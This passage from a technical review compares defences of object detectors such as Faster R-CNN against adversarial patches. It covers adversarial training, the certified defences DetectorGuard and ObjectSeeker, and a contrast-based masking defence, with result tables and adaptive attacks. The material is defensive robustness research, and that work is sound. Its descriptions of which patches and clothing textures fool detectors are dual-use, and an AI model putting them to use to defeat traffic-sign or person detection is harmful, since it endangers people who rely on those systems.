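The defended detector did almost as well against directly optimised patches made with the old weights as it did against random noise. It lost nearly all of this protection when the attacker had the new weights. It also did badly against the patches with more natural textures, even when the attacker had only the old weights. Gittings and colleagues suggest that the generator didn't produce a wide enough range of patches, which would explain both failures. The defence lowered the detector's score on clean images by only 0.4 points, or 0.8 with a larger backbone.

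Gittings and colleagues calculated mAP over the same ten classes that the patches imitated, so false detections at the patch probably account for much of the drop.

*REAP*, the benchmark of simulated patches on real traffic signs, gives a more favourable result for disappearance and relabelling attacks. During training, it optimised a new patch for each sign in only five steps, starting from the patch saved in the previous pass through the data. It placed the patches at random positions so that the detector would not learn to expect them in one spot. The table gives the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed or mislabelled, with mAP in brackets. The attacker had access to the tested detector's weights.

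| Patch | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% (72.9) | 3.1% (73.3) |
| Small | 15.4% (59.4) | 3.8% (71.8) |
| Medium | 22.4% (46.5) | 6.1% (66.8) |
| Large | 50.0% (18.2) | 13.9% (56.3) |

With the small patch, the adversarially trained detector missed slightly fewer signs than the ordinary one did without any patch. Adversarial training helped less in the 11-class version of the benchmark, where it reduced the large patch's success rate from 82.0% of signs to 53.6%. *REAP* reports that adversarial training lowers mAP on clean images by about five points, but the table shows a slight gain for Faster R-CNN.

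These results surprised the researchers, who checked whether their attack was too weak. In the 11-class version, they optimised a separate small patch for each sign instead of one for each class, and the success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. Patches made on other detectors mostly did worse, as one would expect if the defence was real. The researchers still call for more research before anyone relies on the result.

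The benchmark's results for DINO are a reason for caution. After adversarial training, DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. The researchers suspect that it overfitted to patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, which would help against disappearance attacks but could make it easier to fool into detecting signs that aren't there. *REAP* did not test such creation attacks.

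Adversarial training did far less for Faster R-CNN on COCO in Liu, Levine and colleagues' tests. It raised mAP under 75-pixel patches only from 19.8 to 23.5 and lowered mAP on clean images from 49.0 to 40.2. Traffic signs are easier to defend because they vary little and the attacker's patch had to work on a whole class of them. On COCO, the detector had to recognise 80 kinds of object, and the attacker optimised a new patch for each photograph. The team also stopped training after ten passes through the data because each pass took 32 hours on ten graphics processors.

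The training patches also have to resemble the ones the detector will face. In *AdROD*, a baseline trained on patches for people did noticeably worse against attacks on stop signs than one trained on patches for stop signs.

### Proofs for small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed, whatever its pixels. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well an attacker searched for a patch. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) introduced the first such defence for object detectors and tested it with Faster R-CNN.

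DetectorGuard runs a second network beside the detector. This network estimates where in the image there is an object of any kind, using features that each depend on a window of only 33 by 33 pixels. The windows lie 8 pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{32 + 33 - 1}{8} \right\rceil = 8$$

features in each direction. That is 64 of the 2,304 features in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. The network also limits how much any feature can contribute, which makes it possible to calculate the worst result that a patch at a given position could cause. If the network finds a cluster of object evidence that no box from Faster R-CNN covers, the system raises an alert.

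To certify an object, software checks whether the evidence for it would survive the worst case at every allowed patch position. If it would, the system is guaranteed to either draw a box over at least part of the object or raise an alert. The guarantee does not cover the label or how well the box fits. It applies only to disappearance attacks with a single patch, and only to objects that the detector finds in the clean image.

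*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee without alerts. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. A small patch will lie entirely on one side of some of these lines. When that side is blacked out, the detector sees no pixels from the attacker, so its output is the same whatever the patch contains.

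The system then has to merge boxes from many partial images. It discards a box $b_m$ from a partial image if a box from the full image covers more than a share $\tau = 0.6$ of it. The attacker can manipulate the full-image boxes, so the proof has to allow for a false one replacing a correct one. If $b$ is the true box of the object, the remaining box covers more than

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|}$$

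of the object, where $|\cdot|$ is an area and $b_m \setminus b$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the object. Take an object of 10,000 pixels and a partial box of 5,500 pixels, 500 of them outside the object. The result is $(3{,}300-500)/10{,}000$, or 28%. In the main tests, an object counts as certified if this number is above zero for every patch position, so the guaranteed box may cover only a sliver of the object. Unlike DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker can also certify the label.

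Xiang and colleagues did not certify Faster R-CNN. Their closest test used Mask R-CNN with a newer transformer backbone. The table shows the percentage of all objects that each system certified. The patch covers about 0.6% of the image for DetectorGuard and 1% for ObjectSeeker. KITTI is a collection of driving photographs.

| Patch position | DetectorGuard, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | DetectorGuard, KITTI | ObjectSeeker, VOC | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
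|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 25.7% | 10.7% | 31.6% | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| Close to it | 19.4% | 6.8% | 11.0% | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| On it | 8.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 22.5% | 11.7% |

If the attacker can put a sticker on the object, DetectorGuard with Faster R-CNN guarantees the detection of only one object in 50 on COCO. This share is low partly because more than 44% of COCO objects are, according to Xiang and Mittal, smaller than the patch, which could cover them completely. The guarantee also has to hold for every patch position. With a patch near the object, detection was guaranteed for about 60% of dogs in VOC, which tend to be large in the picture.

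An attacker may still fail to hide an object that has no certificate. When Zheng and colleagues tested both systems with Faster R-CNN against one real attack, person AP was 70.63 with DetectorGuard and 71.45 with ObjectSeeker, compared with 43.67 without a defence. NutNet, which looks for areas unlike normal images, reached 86.12, but it is uncertified and so offers no guarantee against a better attack.

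Both systems lower accuracy on clean images by about a point or less. DetectorGuard's false alerts may be a bigger problem. On KITTI, it raised a false alert on 1.4% of clean images, which would be about 25 a minute for video at 30 frames a second. ObjectSeeker raises no alerts, but the detector must process dozens of partial images for every photograph.

### Masking and adversarial training together

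The strongest recent result for Faster R-CNN comes from *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (April 2026). It combines a mask meant to catch high-contrast patterns with a detector that other researchers had adversarially trained against faint changes to whole images. Patterns too faint to trigger the mask should have little effect on this detector.

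The mask, called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), needs no trained segmenter. It converts the image to grey and measures the contrast in each block of four pixels, with values $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$:

$$F = \tfrac12\sqrt{(b+d-a-c)^2 + (c+d-a-b)^2 + (a+d-b-c)^2}.$$

A flat block gives 0 and a black and white checkerboard gives 1. After smoothing, ASD marks every area where $F$ exceeds 0.17. It repeats this at two coarser scales to find larger patterns, then blurs everything it has marked. Blurring at the coarser scales can also erase people who appear small, so the system runs the detector on four versions of the image, from unblurred to blurred at all three scales, and merges the boxes.

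The researchers tried three adaptive attacks on ASD. One followed the gradient through the blur and the detector, another added a penalty for contrast, and the third restricted the patch to greys between 0.415 and 0.585, which are too similar to each other to trigger the mask. The table gives AP for people, with attacks optimised against each version of the detector. The two clothing textures appear on computer-rendered people, and the other patterns appear on photographs.

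| Attack | No defence | ASD only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 96.21 | 96.34 | 95.96 | 96.12 |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 36.99 | 58.78 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
| Xu and colleagues' T-shirt patch | 8.93 | 60.16 | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| Hu and colleagues' repeating texture | 0.21 | 15.86 | 29.08 | 70.08 |
| Camouflage-style clothing | 0.32 | 4.71 | 39.59 | 54.64 |

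The combination did best against every attack, and against the repeating texture it did far better than either part alone. However, AP still fell by a third, to 62, under the T-shirt patch. The defence also lowered accuracy on COCO from 37.4 to 34.9 by the dataset's own scoring rule and increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

The theoretical argument for combining the two parts has a gap. The researchers prove that a small change to every pixel can cause only a small change in contrast. They then conclude that any low-contrast pattern must be a small change to the image, but this is the converse and doesn't follow. A plain grey sticker on a black coat has no contrast inside it, yet it changes the coat's pixels a lot. The case for the defence therefore rests on the experiments. The attack restricted to similar greys tests this weakness, and AP stayed at 92.71 with both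 parts in place. But the researchers designed these attacks themselves, and SAC also looked strong until other groups attacked it.

The stronger defences now have adversarial training in common. *PBCAT* (2025) reports that adaptive clothing textures broke every defence it tested that did not use adversarial training. Its own method trains on patches as well as faint changes, which improved detection under Hu and colleagues' texture by 29.7% over training on faint changes alone.

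Adversarial training can help greatly against printed clothes, even without a mask. The April 2026 study reused Hu and colleagues' videos of people in clothes made to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. On 192 frames, that detector had a person AP of 0.23, while the adversarially trained one had 99.01. Retraining alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because Wu and colleagues' patch still worked on a copy of Faster R-CNN retrained in the ordinary way. None of the clothes in the videos were optimised against the adversarially trained detector.
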